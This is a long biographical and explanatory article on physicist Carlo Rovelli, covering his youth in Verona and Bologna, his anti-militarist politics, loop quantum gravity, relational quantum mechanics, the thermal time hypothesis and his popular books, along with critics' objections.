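# Carlo Rovelli: physicist, popular science writer and naturalist about minds and machines

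## Who is Carlo Rovelli, and how did he come to physics?

Carlo Rovelli (born in Verona on 3 May 1956) is an Italian theoretical physicist and writer. He helped found loop quantum gravity, an approach to gravity in which space consists of tiny separate grains, and he proposed relational quantum mechanics, in which a thing has properties only in relation to another. He is best known for *Seven Brief Lessons on Physics*, a book of fewer than a hundred pages that began as newspaper columns, and for its successors. He has also written on meaning and consciousness, and has made a few remarks about artificial intelligence.

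Readers come to him for real physics in short, literary prose. The British magazine Prospect, which interviewed him in the summer of 2026, attributes much of the appeal to the mixture of hard science and poetry. His writing also contains an unusual amount of doubt. When Moore and Spanner (2021), in *We Are Such Stuff…*, suggested to him that popular science writers like to speak of certainty, he replied that he tries to do the opposite. He thinks people who cling to certainty either despair when they lose it or fight to defend it.

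Nearly every account of Rovelli's early life comes from Rovelli himself, usually in interviews he gave after his bestsellers. He told much the same story years before he was famous, in a prologue he wrote as he neared fifty, which makes it less likely that he embellished it later. The prologue appears in *A što ako vrijeme ne postoji?* (Rovelli, 2015), the Croatian edition of an older book about time. The versions agree on the outline and differ on a few details.

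### Verona and Bologna

Rovelli was an only child, and his father was an engineer who ran his own company. He went to the Liceo Scipione Maffei, a classical secondary school that put Greek and history ahead of mathematics. In the prologue he remembers it as culturally rich, pretentious and provincial. He fought constantly with several teachers who had been fascists before the war and at heart still were. It did not help that his family had moved to Verona only shortly before he was born. He told the magazine Huck, in *The hippie activist who became a game-changing scientist*, that in a small provincial town this makes you a stranger for life.

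Rovelli dropped out of school at one point, and his father stopped supporting him, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Carlo Rovelli joins SFI's Fractal Faculty* (2024). At sixteen he hitchhiked into the Soviet bloc and came back distrusting both sides' accounts of the Cold War.

Rovelli enrolled at the University of Bologna partly to put off military service. He was good at mathematics but more drawn to philosophy. He chose physics because, as he now recounts with some amusement, he thought philosophical problems were too important to discuss in a school. After his first year, he left to hitchhike around the United States and Canada for nine months. He worked when he ran out of money, and he used LSD when it was available.

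Back in Bologna he joined the student revolt of 1977, in which a new left clashed with the Communists who ran the city. He told Eaton (2018), in *Rock star physicist Carlo Rovelli on why time is an illusion*, that the movement ranged from mystic hippies to Leninists and Trotskyists, who all wanted a world without classes, war, private property or the family. Rovelli worked at Radio Alice, an unlicensed station that let anyone speak on air. He says he helped found it, though some biographies credit him with founding only a sister station in Verona, Radio Anguana. With Enrico Palandri, Maurizio Torrealta and Claudio Piersanti he put together *Bologna marzo 1977: fatti nostri* ("our own business"), a book about the revolt that they had to print in secret. It sold well. The authorities charged him with crimes of opinion over it but never took the case to trial.

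The revolution did not come. Rovelli says the movement rested on "a very bad reading of reality", because a minority of young people had mistaken their own dreams for everyone else's concerns. He told Eaton that they were "just a bunch of kids dreaming" who had thought of themselves as a Leninist vanguard.

### Why physics took the place of politics

About halfway through his degree, Rovelli had no idea what to do with his life. A career, money and a little power all struck him as sad. Until then he had studied to pass exams and to stay out of the army. In his third year he reached twentieth-century physics and found in it what he had failed to find in politics. He had thought that social life might be different from how it looked, and now he saw that the whole universe might be too. In the prologue he says that he left a failed cultural revolution for a lasting revolution in thought.

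In the same pages, Rovelli gives a less romantic and probably more informative explanation, which is that science was a compromise. It let him keep his appetite for change and his freedom to think while reducing the conflict that both caused with the people around him, and it was work that society respected. He kept his political opinions, but he told Huck that he had lost hope of being effective in politics and had wondered whether he could achieve more as a scientist.

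Rovelli often says that change attracted him to science. The American physicist Brian Greene works on string theory, the best-known rival to loop quantum gravity, and has written that as a boy he loved science for its certainty and solidity. "For me, it was exactly the opposite", Rovelli told Moore and Spanner: he liked science because it is always in motion and its rules get broken. He suggested that such differences of temperament shape which theories people prefer. This is convincing as a remark about himself, but it is a weak explanation of why physicists believe what they do, and his own case complicates it. In Quanta Magazine's *Carlo Rovelli’s Radical Perspective on Reality*, he describes loop quantum gravity as very conservative in its method, since it adds no new particles, fields or other hypotheses to existing physics. In his view, the radical part is what follows from taking the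 existing theories seriously.

### Two theories that do not fit together

The first of those theories is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. It describes gravity as the changing geometry of space and time. Mass bends this geometry, which in turn determines how masses move. One result, which accurate clocks confirm, is that time passes slightly faster in the mountains than at sea level.

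Quantum mechanics, which Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others developed in the 1920s, describes atoms and the particles that make them up. At that scale, many quantities that look continuous, such as the energy of an atom, change only in minimum steps, or quanta. The theory also gives probabilities for the results of measurements, whereas older physics gave definite predictions.

Quantum mechanics and general relativity have both passed every test so far, but each relies on ideas that the other rules out. Quantum mechanics in its usual form needs a fixed space and a uniform time, which Einstein did away with. General relativity treats matter and energy as smooth and definite, but in quantum mechanics they are neither. Rovelli pictures two professors in neighbouring lecture rooms, each teaching things that would make no sense in the other's class.

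Physicists can usually use either general relativity or quantum mechanics and ignore the other. They need both to describe what happens at distances of around 10⁻³³ centimetres, about a hundred billion billion times smaller than a proton, as at the centre of a black hole or in the first moments of the universe. No instrument can measure anything near that scale, so experiments give very little guidance. Quantum gravity is the search for a theory that applies quantum mechanics to gravity, and so to space and time.

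Rovelli concedes to Moore and Spanner that there is no reason in principle why general relativity and quantum mechanics should be reconcilable. He offers the history of physics only as a reason to try. Kepler described planets moving in ellipses, Galileo described falling bodies tracing parabolas, and Newton showed that one equation covers both. Looking for coherence has worked for three centuries, so Rovelli treats the clash between the two theories as an opportunity.

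He found the problem in his fourth year, in an article by the English physicist Chris Isham, though he did not understand much of it. His professors begged him to stay away, saying that the road led nowhere and he would never get a job. This reminded him of a children's story by Gianni Rodari, in which a stubborn boy takes the road that goes nowhere and finds a castle with a princess and jewels. He cheerfully reports that the same thing happened to him.

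In 2026 he told Prospect that he had also chosen quantum gravity because his generation had grown up with the bomb and he was convinced that nobody could use quantum gravity to kill people. The two motives are compatible, but in a much earlier chapter about the choice he mentioned only the lure of time and space and a young man's obstinacy. He may have emphasized the pacifist motive partly because he was asked in 2026.

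### The career

Rovelli started late, taking his Bologna degree in 1981, at 25, and his doctorate at Padua in 1986, at 30. He told Times Higher Education, in *From hippy activist to science guru* (2022), that in some countries this would "just kill a career". The physics database INSPIRE, in its entry *Carlo Rovelli*, lists Marco Toller as his doctoral adviser. However, nobody at Padua knew enough quantum gravity to teach it, so Rovelli designed his own course of study, and for a long time he published nothing.

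In 1986 he arrived at Imperial College London, where Isham worked, and enjoyed seeing men in white shirts and ties argue with barefoot people. He also had a place at the University of Rome through an Italian scholarship, with a small basement office where, by his account, everyone forgot about him. He used the time to write to physicists abroad, asking to visit. His most important visit was to Lee Smolin at Yale, where Rovelli obtained a fellowship in 1987. The two became friends, worked late into the night and began loop quantum gravity together. In 1989 he spent time at Syracuse University in New York State and at the International School for Advanced Studies in Trieste.

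The Italian authorities briefly detained Rovelli for refusing military service, almost certainly in 1987. The New Statesman's *Carlo Rovelli Q&A* (2021) and Closer to Truth's *Carlo Rovelli* both give that year, and Times Higher Education says "in the 1980s". Some biographies give 1977, the year of the student revolt, but he was a student then, which let him postpone his service until his doctorate ended in 1986.

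After he and Smolin had made their names, Italian universities offered him jobs, but he went to the University of Pittsburgh, where he was on the faculty from 1990 to 2000. His colleagues there included relativists such as Ted Newman, and he could argue with philosophers of science such as John Earman. The University of Pittsburgh's *Carlo Rovelli* also lists an affiliated professorship in history and philosophy of science, which he kept after leaving for France.

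Rovelli took philosophy seriously, and he calls himself a naturalist, someone who holds that human beings, including their minds and cultures, are part of nature and that we can study them as such. He doesn't think this makes people only atoms. He told Moore and Spanner that his small house in Verona is a pile of bricks and also a place that holds his past, and he sees no contradiction between the two.

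In 2000 he moved to Marseille, to a university that became part of Aix-Marseille University in 2012, and founded the quantum gravity group at its Centre de Physique Théorique. He appears to have retired from his professorship. IAI TV's *Carlo Rovelli* describes him as emeritus professor there, which would fit his age, as he turned 70 in May 2026. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Carlo Rovelli* still lists him as a full professor, but that entry may be out of date.

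His other posts are easier to confirm. He is an adjunct professor of philosophy at Western University in Ontario, which the Rotman Institute is part of. The Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Ontario, made him a Distinguished Visiting Research Chair, a title for scientists who make long research visits while keeping their permanent jobs elsewhere. Since autumn 2023 he has also belonged to the Fractal Faculty of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems in New Mexico.

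### Public politics

Once he was famous, Rovelli again had an audience for his political views, and he has used it mostly to argue against military spending. In December 2021 he launched the Global Peace Dividend, an open letter whose signatories, including some fifty Nobel laureates, asked all governments to negotiate a joint cut of 2% a year in military budgets for five years. Half the savings would go to a United Nations fund to fight pandemics, climate change and extreme poverty.

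In a speech at the Labour Day concert in Rome on 1 May 2023, Rovelli railed against those who market weapons and attacked the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Concertone, Rovelli attacks Crosetto*. Crosetto called the accusations totally ridiculous. The Italian organisers of the 2024 Frankfurt Book Fair then withdrew Rovelli's invitation, but restored it after a public outcry.

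*85 Seconds to Midnight*, published in June 2026, is a short history of nuclear weapons. Its title is the current setting of the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' measure of how close the world is to catastrophe. Rovelli presents that history as a series of mistakes. The United States built the bomb in the false belief that Hitler was close to having one, and the Korean War grew out of Moscow and Washington misjudging what the other would do. His treatment of Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who split uranium in 1934 without realising it, caused particular offence in Italy. Rovelli replies that mistakes in science are not shameful, and that people were really upset by his remark that Fermi never publicly showed any unease about Hiroshima.

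The more serious complaint is that his constant appeal to see the other side amounts to arguing for appeasement, above all of Russia. Rovelli answers that the invasion of Ukraine was "criminal, illegal, morally indefensible and an obvious mistake", and that understanding how it looks from Moscow is necessary to end such conflicts. He also admits to Prospect that the book is polemic as well as history. He says he checked the facts, chose a narrative, and wanted to make a point.

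This addresses the charge that he excuses the invasion, but it does less to address the worry about deterrence, that a Europe that declined to rearm might be no safer. The 2021 letter avoids that problem because everyone would cut together, but Rovelli has also signed open letters against European rearmament in particular, and the worry does apply to those. His own book makes it harder to dismiss. He points out that Libya gave up its nuclear programme and was bombed, while North Korea kept its weapons and was left alone, and he writes that for a small country the bomb is "life insurance". He thinks the danger comes from the large powers, which use the bomb to dominate, but a reader who accepts his point about North Korea has a reason to think that weapons sometimes keep the peace.

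## What did he contribute to the physics of space and of quantum theory?

Rovelli built loop quantum gravity with other people over about ten years, and he proposed relational quantum mechanics more or less alone.

### From distances to loops

A quantum theory of gravity has no fixed space to rely on, so it has to describe the geometry itself. Since the 1960s physicists had had a candidate equation for the quantum states of geometry, the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, but its original version used distances as the basic variables and was close to unusable.

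In 1986 Abhay Ashtekar, building on work by Amitabha Sen, rewrote general relativity in new variables. He replaced distances with a connection, which is a rule for how a direction turns as you carry it along a path. If you carry an arrow around a loop on the curved surface of the Earth without twisting it, it comes back pointing a different way, and the amount it has turned measures the curvature inside the loop. The new variables made the equations of gravity simpler. Physicists already used connections to describe electromagnetism and the nuclear forces, so they could also borrow tools from those theories.

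Ted Jacobson and Lee Smolin soon found exact solutions to the new version of the Wheeler–DeWitt equation. They built a quantum state from the total turning around a closed loop. The state solves the equation as long as the loop is smooth and never crosses itself. Rovelli then visited Smolin at Yale, and in 1987 the two proposed to treat loops as the basic ingredients of the theory and to build every other quantum state of gravity out of them.

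Rovelli (1997), in *Loop Quantum Gravity*, a review for the theory's tenth anniversary, credits Rodolfo Gambini and Antoni Trias with describing other forces in terms of loops long before the method was applied to gravity. The method ran into difficulties with those forces that don't arise with gravity. Without a fixed background, position only means position relative to something else, so shifting everything at once leaves the situation unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter where a loop lies, only how it is knotted, and a vast number of redundant states drop out. Such a loop is itself a bit of space and isn't located in anything else.

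Rovelli described the theory as existing physics with nothing added. This is nearly true, but his own review lists one further assumption, that a quantum state concentrated on a one-dimensional line makes mathematical sense. In ordinary quantum field theory, such a state generally doesn't. Rovelli argued that gravity is an exception, because the freedom to slide a loop around in effect smears it over all of space. He wrote that if the approach was wrong, this assumption would probably be the reason. He thought it explained some of the resistance from particle physicists, who had good grounds for distrusting it.

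### Spin networks and the smallest areas

Loops were awkward to use because many different combinations of them described the same state. Rovelli and Smolin fixed this in 1995 with spin networks, which the British physicist Roger Penrose had invented years earlier for another purpose. A spin network is a graph of nodes and links, with each link carrying a number j (½, 1, 3/2 and so on). Each node represents a small region with a volume, and a link between two nodes represents the surface separating their regions.

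The numbers on the links fix the areas. This is the result that Rovelli considered the most important in the theory, and he and Smolin published it in 1995. In its modern form it reads:

A = 8πγ (ħG/c³) Σ √(j(j+1))

A is the area of a surface, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The quantity ħG/c³ is the Planck area, about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres. The sum Σ runs over all the links that cross the surface, and j is the number on each link. γ is a pure number called the Barbero–Immirzi parameter, whose value the theory does not fix.

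If a single link with j = ½ crosses a surface and γ = 1, the surface has an area of 8π√(½ × 3/2), or about 21.8 Planck areas (5.7 × 10⁻⁶⁹ square metres). A square centimetre would need about 1.8 × 10⁶⁴ such links, which is why space looks smooth. With j = 1, the same surface would have 35.5 Planck areas, and the formula allows nothing in between. In *Discreteness of Area and Volume in Quantum Gravity*, Rovelli and Smolin took this as a prediction that a sufficiently precise measurement of area would always give one of the values the formula allows, much as an atom only ever has certain energies.

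The original formula used whole-number "colours" equal to 2j, had a different factor in front and contained no γ. Renate Loll later corrected a numerical error in the volumes, and Ashtekar and Jerzy Lewandowski derived the areas by a separate mathematical method. The first area calculation had left out surfaces that pass through a node. Rovelli, Simonetta Frittelli and Luis Lehner included them in *The complete spectrum of the area from recoupling theory*, and their answer agreed with Ashtekar and Lewandowski's. Agreement between independent methods is good evidence that the calculation is right, though it can't show that the result describes nature.

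Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, warns against picturing the nodes too literally as grains, like sand. The number of nodes depends on how finely one chooses to describe a region, and that choice has nothing to do with quantum theory. Quantum theory limits the areas and volumes to certain values.

### How space changes

Spin networks describe which geometries are possible, but a theory of gravity must also give the probability that one geometry turns into another. Thomas Thiemann constructed a reasonably well-defined equation for this in 1996. Within a year, other researchers worried that it might not reproduce general relativity at large scales.

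In *"Sum over Surfaces" form of Loop Quantum Gravity*, Reisenberger and Rovelli (1997) recast Thiemann's equation in the style of Richard Feynman, who calculated a particle's behaviour by adding up contributions from every path it might take. In their version, a spin network takes the place of the particle. As the network changes, its links sweep out surfaces, which meet at points, called vertices, where the network rearranges itself, for instance where one node becomes three. Physicists call the resulting structure a spin foam. Each vertex contributes a factor. One multiplies the factors within each foam, then adds the results for all the foams that connect the initial network to the final one. Reisenberger and Rovelli found that the answer stays finite at every step of the approximation. They worked only with a simplified "Euclidean" version of gravity, in which time behaves like a fourth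 direction of space.

The theory then needed the right factor at the vertex. The best-studied candidate came from John Barrett and Louis Crane, but its states did not quite match spin networks, it did not properly define volume, and it seemed to get the behaviour of weak gravitational waves wrong. In *Flipped spinfoam vertex and loop gravity* (2007), Engle, Pereira and Rovelli traced all these faults to Barrett and Crane's requirement that certain geometrical conditions hold exactly, which in a quantum theory can delete real information about the geometry. Engle and colleagues required the conditions to hold only on average. This restored the missing information and made the states at the boundary of a foam exactly the spin networks of the older theory.

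This too was Euclidean, and it used a fixed division of spacetime into cells. Etera Livine joined them for a version that also covers ordinary spacetime. Researchers call it the EPRL model, after the four surnames, and it is now the standard form of the dynamics. Physicists have used spin foams to estimate, for example, what happens when a black hole has almost finished evaporating. The calculation suggests that it very probably turns into a white hole, which is a black hole run backwards, so things can leave it but not enter.

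None of these equations contains a variable for time. Rovelli's thermal time hypothesis is a separate proposal about where time comes from.

### The case against loops

No experiment supports loop quantum gravity. Rovelli wrote this in 1997, repeated it at Princeton in 2024 and called it the theory's main shortcoming in an interview with Quanta Magazine in October 2025. He hoped the theory might explain features of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. He also hoped for evidence from long-lived black holes weighing about ten micrograms, which he said should exist. They would interact with other matter only through gravity and might even be dark matter. He and his colleagues are thinking about how to detect a "wind" of them. Detecting one would be a spectacular discovery, but it would not prove loop quantum gravity right, because physicists have predicted tiny black-hole remnants on other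 grounds too.

Critics also object that a grainy space should make light of different wavelengths travel at different speeds, contrary to Einstein. Rovelli replies that the theory has changed over the past twenty years and that the current version keeps the speed of light constant at all physical wavelengths. This removes the conflict with Einstein, but it also removes a way to test the theory.

No theory of quantum gravity has experimental support, so the harder question for loop quantum gravity in particular is whether it reproduces general relativity at large scales, as any quantum theory of gravity must. *Nonlocal correlations for semiclassical states in loop quantum gravity* (2025) reports that researchers have shown this for simple models of the universe, and that the EPRL model gives the right behaviour for weak gravitational waves over long distances. The question is still open for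 spacetimes in general, and researchers have yet to fully solve the older equation of the kind Thiemann wrote down.

Rovelli himself points out further problems. Nobody is sure that the different versions of the theory are equivalent, the equations remain very hard to solve, and collisions between particles seem to produce infinite amounts of low-energy radiation. That is a lot of problems for a theory nearly forty years old, though it is to his credit that he raises them.

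String theory has always had many more people working on it than loop quantum gravity. String theorists want one theory of all the forces, in which gravity is one of the ways tiny strings vibrate, and they usually start from a background space in which the strings move. Rovelli thinks this ignores the main lesson of general relativity. Particle physicists see little reason to treat gravity separately from the other forces. In his 1997 review, Rovelli recalled hearing that loop quantum gravity must be wrong because it has only four dimensions and lacks supersymmetry, a symmetry between types of particle that string theory needs. He replied that the world also appears to be four-dimensional and not supersymmetric.

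Rovelli was fairer in comparing the results of string theory and loop quantum gravity. String theorists had derived the known formula for the entropy of a black hole, but only for special kinds of black hole. The loop derivation covered ordinary black holes but left a numerical factor undetermined. Researchers have often chosen the loop theory's free parameter, γ, to make that factor come out right, so the agreement is a weaker test. Rovelli even suggested that the two approaches might converge, since string theory lacked a formulation that did not assume a background spacetime and loop theory offered techniques for building one.

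Loop quantum gravity may now have competition on this point too. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a different way to quantize four-dimensional gravity without matter, also with no fixed background. It caused a stir, but *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a post on the physics blog atdotde, concluded that important issues remain before anyone can call the problem solved.

### Two observers and one spin

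Loop quantum gravity does not depend on any particular interpretation of quantum mechanics, and in 1997 Rovelli told his readers to use whichever they preferred. By then he had his own, which he had sketched in a 1994 preprint, *On Quantum Mechanics*, and published in full in 1996. He later presented it to general readers in *Helgoland*.

Rovelli begins *Relational Quantum Mechanics* by comparing quantum mechanics with special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz had written down the formulas of special relativity before Einstein and explained them by a force that squeezed moving bodies. Einstein kept the formulas but dropped the assumption that two events are simultaneous for everyone or for no one. Rovelli wanted to do the same for quantum mechanics, keeping its formulas but dropping the assumption that a thing has the same state for everyone.

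His argument needs only two observers, Alice and Bob. Alice measures the spin of an electron, which always comes out either "up" or "down". Before she measures, the spin is in an equal superposition of the two, so each result has a probability of one half. She finds "up". For Alice the spin is now up, and if she measures again she will get the same result.

Bob is outside her sealed laboratory. He knows how the experiment began, but he has not interacted with it since. Alice and her instruments consist of atoms, so he can apply quantum mechanics to them as well, and he obtains this joint state:

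(|spin up⟩|Alice saw up⟩ + |spin down⟩|Alice saw down⟩) / √2

In Bob's description, neither the spin nor Alice's record of it has a definite value, and the only definite fact is that the two match.

In quantum mechanics, a superposition is physically different from Bob simply not knowing the result yet. In principle, Bob could test whether the electron and Alice together are in exactly the joint state above. The test would succeed every time if they were, but only half the time if the spin were already up for everyone and Bob just hadn't heard. Nobody can do this test with a person, because contact with air and light hides the effect almost at once.

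Rovelli concludes that Alice and Bob are both right, because the spin is up relative to Alice and has no value relative to Bob. If Alice were wrong, no measurement would ever have had a result, since someone outside could describe any of them as Bob does, and physicists would have had no evidence for quantum mechanics. If Bob were wrong, quantum mechanics would fail for systems that contain an observer, and experiments should eventually reveal this, but none has. On this view, "the spin is up" is an incomplete sentence, like "the car is moving at 50 kilometres an hour", which leaves out what the speed is relative to.

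The conclusion rests on two stated hypotheses. One is that all physical systems obey the same rules, including large objects and minds, though Rovelli admits that he has only plausibility arguments for it. The other is that quantum mechanics is complete. Rival interpretations avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of these hypotheses or by adding to the world. In the many-worlds view, both results happen, in different branches of reality. David Bohm's theory gives particles definite positions at all times and adds an equation that governs their motion. Collapse theories change the physics so that superpositions of large objects break down by themselves. Rovelli adds nothing and changes no equation, but he has to give up the idea that a single description of the world holds for everybody.

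Alice's mind plays no part in this. Rovelli uses "observer" in the sense used for speed, and he says that even a table lamp can be one. Things can happen relative to any physical system. A variable takes a value when one system affects another, and it may have no value between such interactions. Rovelli's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Relational Quantum Mechanics*, stresses that "relative" does not mean "subjective". The Earth, for example, has a speed relative to the Sun even though the Sun has no mind.

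### Do they live in the same world?

Suppose Bob now opens the door, measures the spin and asks Alice what she saw. Quantum mechanics guarantees that the answer he hears will match his measurement, so if he finds "down", he will hear Alice say "down".

But Alice found "up", and *Bohr meets Rovelli* (2020) points out that nothing in the interpretation rules this out. The guarantee covers only what Bob finds when he looks at the electron and at Alice, not how either result relates to what Alice found for herself. In 1996 Rovelli had said that there is no absolute fact about how two observers' views compare, because any comparison is a further interaction, which happens relative to someone. The encyclopedia entry gives much the same answer to the charge of solipsism, the view that one can know only one's own experience. This answer shows that Bob will never notice a disagreement, but it doesn't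 address the critics' concern that an undetectable one might exist.

*Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) concludes that the interpretation cannot properly explain how observers exchange information, and rejects the claim that it avoids non-local influences. Lewis (2024), in *A Dilemma for Relational Quantum Mechanics*, calls it self-undermining because physicists believe quantum mechanics on the evidence of results that others have reported and that they remember, and that evidence disappears if no one can learn what others saw.

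Rovelli has conceded most of this. He and the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam wrote that, on the existing version, "RQM itself implies that we should not believe RQM". The problem extends even to memory, since your past self counts as another observer. In *Information is Physical*, Adlam and Rovelli (2022) therefore replaced the rule against comparing perspectives with a postulate they call cross-perspective links. If Alice has measured something, and nothing has since destroyed her record of it, then anyone who measures that record will get the result she got. They reason that Alice's knowledge must be stored in something physical, such as her brain or a notebook, which other people can examine.

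The condition about destroying the record keeps the postulate consistent with quantum mechanics. Bob's test of the joint state would disturb Alice's record, so after running it he could not rely on the record to learn what she originally saw. A human being's record is very robust, while that of a single atom that has "observed" another atom is easy to erase.

This fixes the problem with the evidence, but it makes the theory less radical than it was originally. In *Relational EPR*, an earlier paper by Matteo Smerlak and Rovelli, an event is "only real in relation to a specific observer".

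In the new version, quantum states are still relative but events are not, and Adlam and Rovelli say that the theory is no longer entirely relational. Alice's "up" is now a fact for Bob too, even before he opens the door. His equations still give even odds of "up" and "down", although her record already determines what he will read. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that quantum mechanics is a complete description.

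Some critics think the trade-off is worthwhile. Richard Healey, a philosopher who had argued that relative facts were incompatible with scientific objectivity, accepted that the new postulate met his main objection. Rovelli seems less sure. His encyclopedia entry, which he revised in February 2025, mentions the postulate only in its survey of reactions to the theory, and its main exposition still describes events as happening relative to a system. Later that year, he told Quanta that one can no longer list the things in the world and how they are. That view fits the 1996 theory better than the replacement he and Adlam proposed.

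## What do his popular books argue, and how far did they reach?

Rovelli became a bestselling author at 58 with *Seven Brief Lessons on Physics*, which began as columns in the Sunday supplement of *Il Sole 24 Ore*. The book appeared in Italian in 2014 and in English in 2015. The first six lessons cover general relativity, quantum mechanics, the cosmos, particles, loop quantum gravity and the heat of black holes, with almost no mathematics. In the first lesson, Rovelli describes the year the young Einstein spent loafing in Italy and remarks that people who never waste time get nowhere.

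In the seventh lesson, "Ourselves", Rovelli asks where human beings fit into the world that physics describes. He answers that we are part of nature, and that our feelings and values are no less real for it. He thinks a decision is free when it results from the laws of nature acting inside our own brains, and that nobody needs a freedom that breaks those laws. Many philosophers agree with this view of free will, but no experiment has established it, and readers could easily mistake it for a scientific finding because it follows six lessons of physics.

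By 2021 the book had sold more than a million copies, over 400,000 of them in Italy, and was available in 52 languages. Other published totals include more than two million copies and as few as 41 languages, probably because they date from different years.

### Taking time apart

*The Order of Time* (2017, in English 2018) is the fullest example of Rovelli's method. He takes the everyday idea of time, removes the parts that physics doesn't support, and tries to explain why we believed in them.

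Rovelli begins by explaining that time does not pass at the same rate everywhere. Clocks run faster in the mountains, gaining about three microseconds a year for each kilometre of height. In his Princeton lectures he makes the same point with two identical clocks. One stays on the table while someone throws the other into the air and catches it, and the thrown clock comes back very slightly ahead. Both clocks work correctly, and general relativity gives no reason to call either reading the real time.

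Rovelli next argues that there is no universal present. A signal to the nearest star and back takes more than eight years, even at the speed of light. Some events there are in our past, because news of them could already have reached us. Others are in our future, because someone there could by then have seen what we are doing now. Events in the eight years between are in neither, and nothing in physics picks out one moment of those years as "now". Between Paris and Princeton the same gap lasts only about four hundredths of a second. Nobody notices it, so we imagine that everyone shares a present.

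Rovelli argues that the single age cosmologists give the universe is only an approximation that ignores how unevenly matter is spread. When our galaxy collides with Andromeda, different amounts of time will have passed in each since the Big Bang.

Then he turns to the direction of time. The basic equations of mechanics work equally well backwards, so a film of a planet circling its star looks plausible in reverse. A film of a burning candle looks wrong in reverse because the candle gives off heat. The law that distinguishes past from future is the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never falls (ΔS ≥ 0). This is the only equation in the book's main text.

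Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same to us, and Rovelli explains it with a pack of cards. A pack with its 26 red cards first looks ordered only because we are looking at colour, and shuffling destroys that order. Someone who paid attention to every detail of every card would find every arrangement equally special. Similarly, we describe a gas by a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and ignore the positions of its trillions of molecules. Rovelli concludes that the direction of time belongs to this blurred description and not to the molecules themselves.

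He doesn't mean that it is all in our heads. Candles, clocks and brains all register the direction of time, and they all do it by turning some energy into heat. Memory works the same way. Suppose a hot object at temperature T_H touches a colder one at T_L and passes it an amount of heat Q. The total entropy rises by

ΔS = Q/T_L − Q/T_H

and the second object stays warm for a while, as a trace of the meeting. If one joule passes from 600 to 300 kelvin, the entropy rises by about 0.0017 joules per kelvin. Run backwards, the process would lower the entropy, which is why the world is full of traces of the past and has none of the future. Rovelli has also calculated a limit on how much information such a trace can hold for a given rise in entropy.

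All of this requires entropy to have been low in the past, which is the weakest part of the argument. The usual view is that the early universe started that way. Rovelli suggests that even this might depend on perspective. The past may look orderly only in terms of the particular quantities through which we interact with the world, just as the sky seems to turn because we live on a spinning planet. He calls the idea speculative. It would also require our quantities to be rather special, which would itself need explaining.

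Rovelli told Physics Today's *Author Q&A* (2019) that time has many layers, some of which apply only in limited conditions, although headlines often describe him as calling time an illusion. Similarly, "up" and "down" mean nothing to an astronaut between planets, but nobody calls them illusions on Earth. He thinks relativity describes how things change without one clock for all of them, and he rejects the idea that it makes the universe a frozen block in which nothing happens.

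### The thermal time hypothesis

In 1993, Rovelli proposed the thermal time hypothesis to explain why time seems to flow if the basic equations of quantum gravity contain no time variable. He then extended it to quantum theory with the French mathematician Alain Connes.

Physicists normally start from a formula for a system's energy, H, which determines how the system changes in time. A system at a steady temperature T settles into equilibrium, where the probability ρ of each microscopic state is proportional to

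e^(−H/kT)

with k standing for Boltzmann's constant. Connes and Rovelli (1994), in *Von Neumann algebra automorphisms and time-thermodynamics relation in general covariant quantum theories*, read this formula backwards. If you know ρ, then −ln ρ gives you back H/kT, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The statistical state therefore already contains the flow of time. In a theory that has no time to begin with, they proposed to take the system's statistical state, calculate −ln ρ, and call the flow it generates time. For quantum fields, where this simple formula can fail, a theorem by Minoru Tomita and Masamichi Takesaki supplies the flow.

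For an ordinary gas, the procedure gives ordinary time in different units. One second on a clock equals kT/ħ units of thermal time, or about 4 × 10¹³ at room temperature. *Thermodynamics without Time* (2024) explains temperature as the rate at which thermal time runs compared with a clock.

The hypothesis differs from the argument about entropy, though the two are easy to confuse. *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) quotes a passage in which Connes and Rovelli look to thermodynamics for "the time flow itself" rather than its direction.

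When Rovelli applied the idea of thermal time to the radiation left over from the Big Bang, in a model with no preferred time, it gave exactly the time cosmologists already use. *Emergence of time in quantum gravity* (2012) tested the idea on observers accelerating through empty space, which quantum theory predicts will feel warm to them. In two cases thermal time was a sensible flow through spacetime, but in a third, part of the flow did not correspond to any movement through spacetime. The procedure therefore doesn't always produce something we would recognise as time.

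The main objection to the thermal time hypothesis is that it is circular. A system is in equilibrium when it stops changing over time, so equilibrium seems a poor starting point for defining time. Chua (2024), in *The Time in Thermal Time*, adds that the mathematics yields a flow for a vast range of states, and most of these flows have nothing to do with time. Every method Chua examines for picking out the relevant flows already relies on time. A state also never changes under its own thermal flow, whereas most things in the world do change. *Physical Coherence and Time's Emergence* (2026) warns that using equilibrium states seems to require a notion of time first.

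Rovelli replied to Chua privately that the hypothesis doesn't define time. He said it assumes some notion of time, perhaps from comparing clocks, and analyses only the aspects of time connected with heat. This avoids the circularity, but it is hard to square with the 1994 paper, which says "we tie the definition of time to thermodynamics". That paper also described the emergence of time from a timeless theory as a basic open problem, whereas by 2024 Rovelli was telling philosophers at Princeton that attempts to "recover" time were ill-conceived. He seems to have changed his mind, and he now uses thermal time to explain much less than he once did. The argument in *The Order of Time* about clocks, the present and entropy doesn't depend on thermal time.

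### *Helgoland*

*Helgoland* (2020; English translation 2021) is named after the North Sea island where Werner Heisenberg, aged 23, worked out the first equations of quantum mechanics in the summer of 1925. Heisenberg stopped trying to describe an electron's path inside an atom and calculated only observable quantities, such as the light it gives off. Rovelli treats this as the first step towards his relational interpretation.

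The book also draws on the philosophy of Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary and Lenin's rival among the Bolsheviks. Lenin wrote a book attacking him as insufficiently materialist. Rovelli sides with Bogdanov because Lenin's idea of matter was about to go out of date, while Bogdanov was more interested in how things are organised than in what they are made of. Rovelli was reading Bogdanov's *Tectology* in 2019 and told Physics Today that it anticipated parts of cybernetics.

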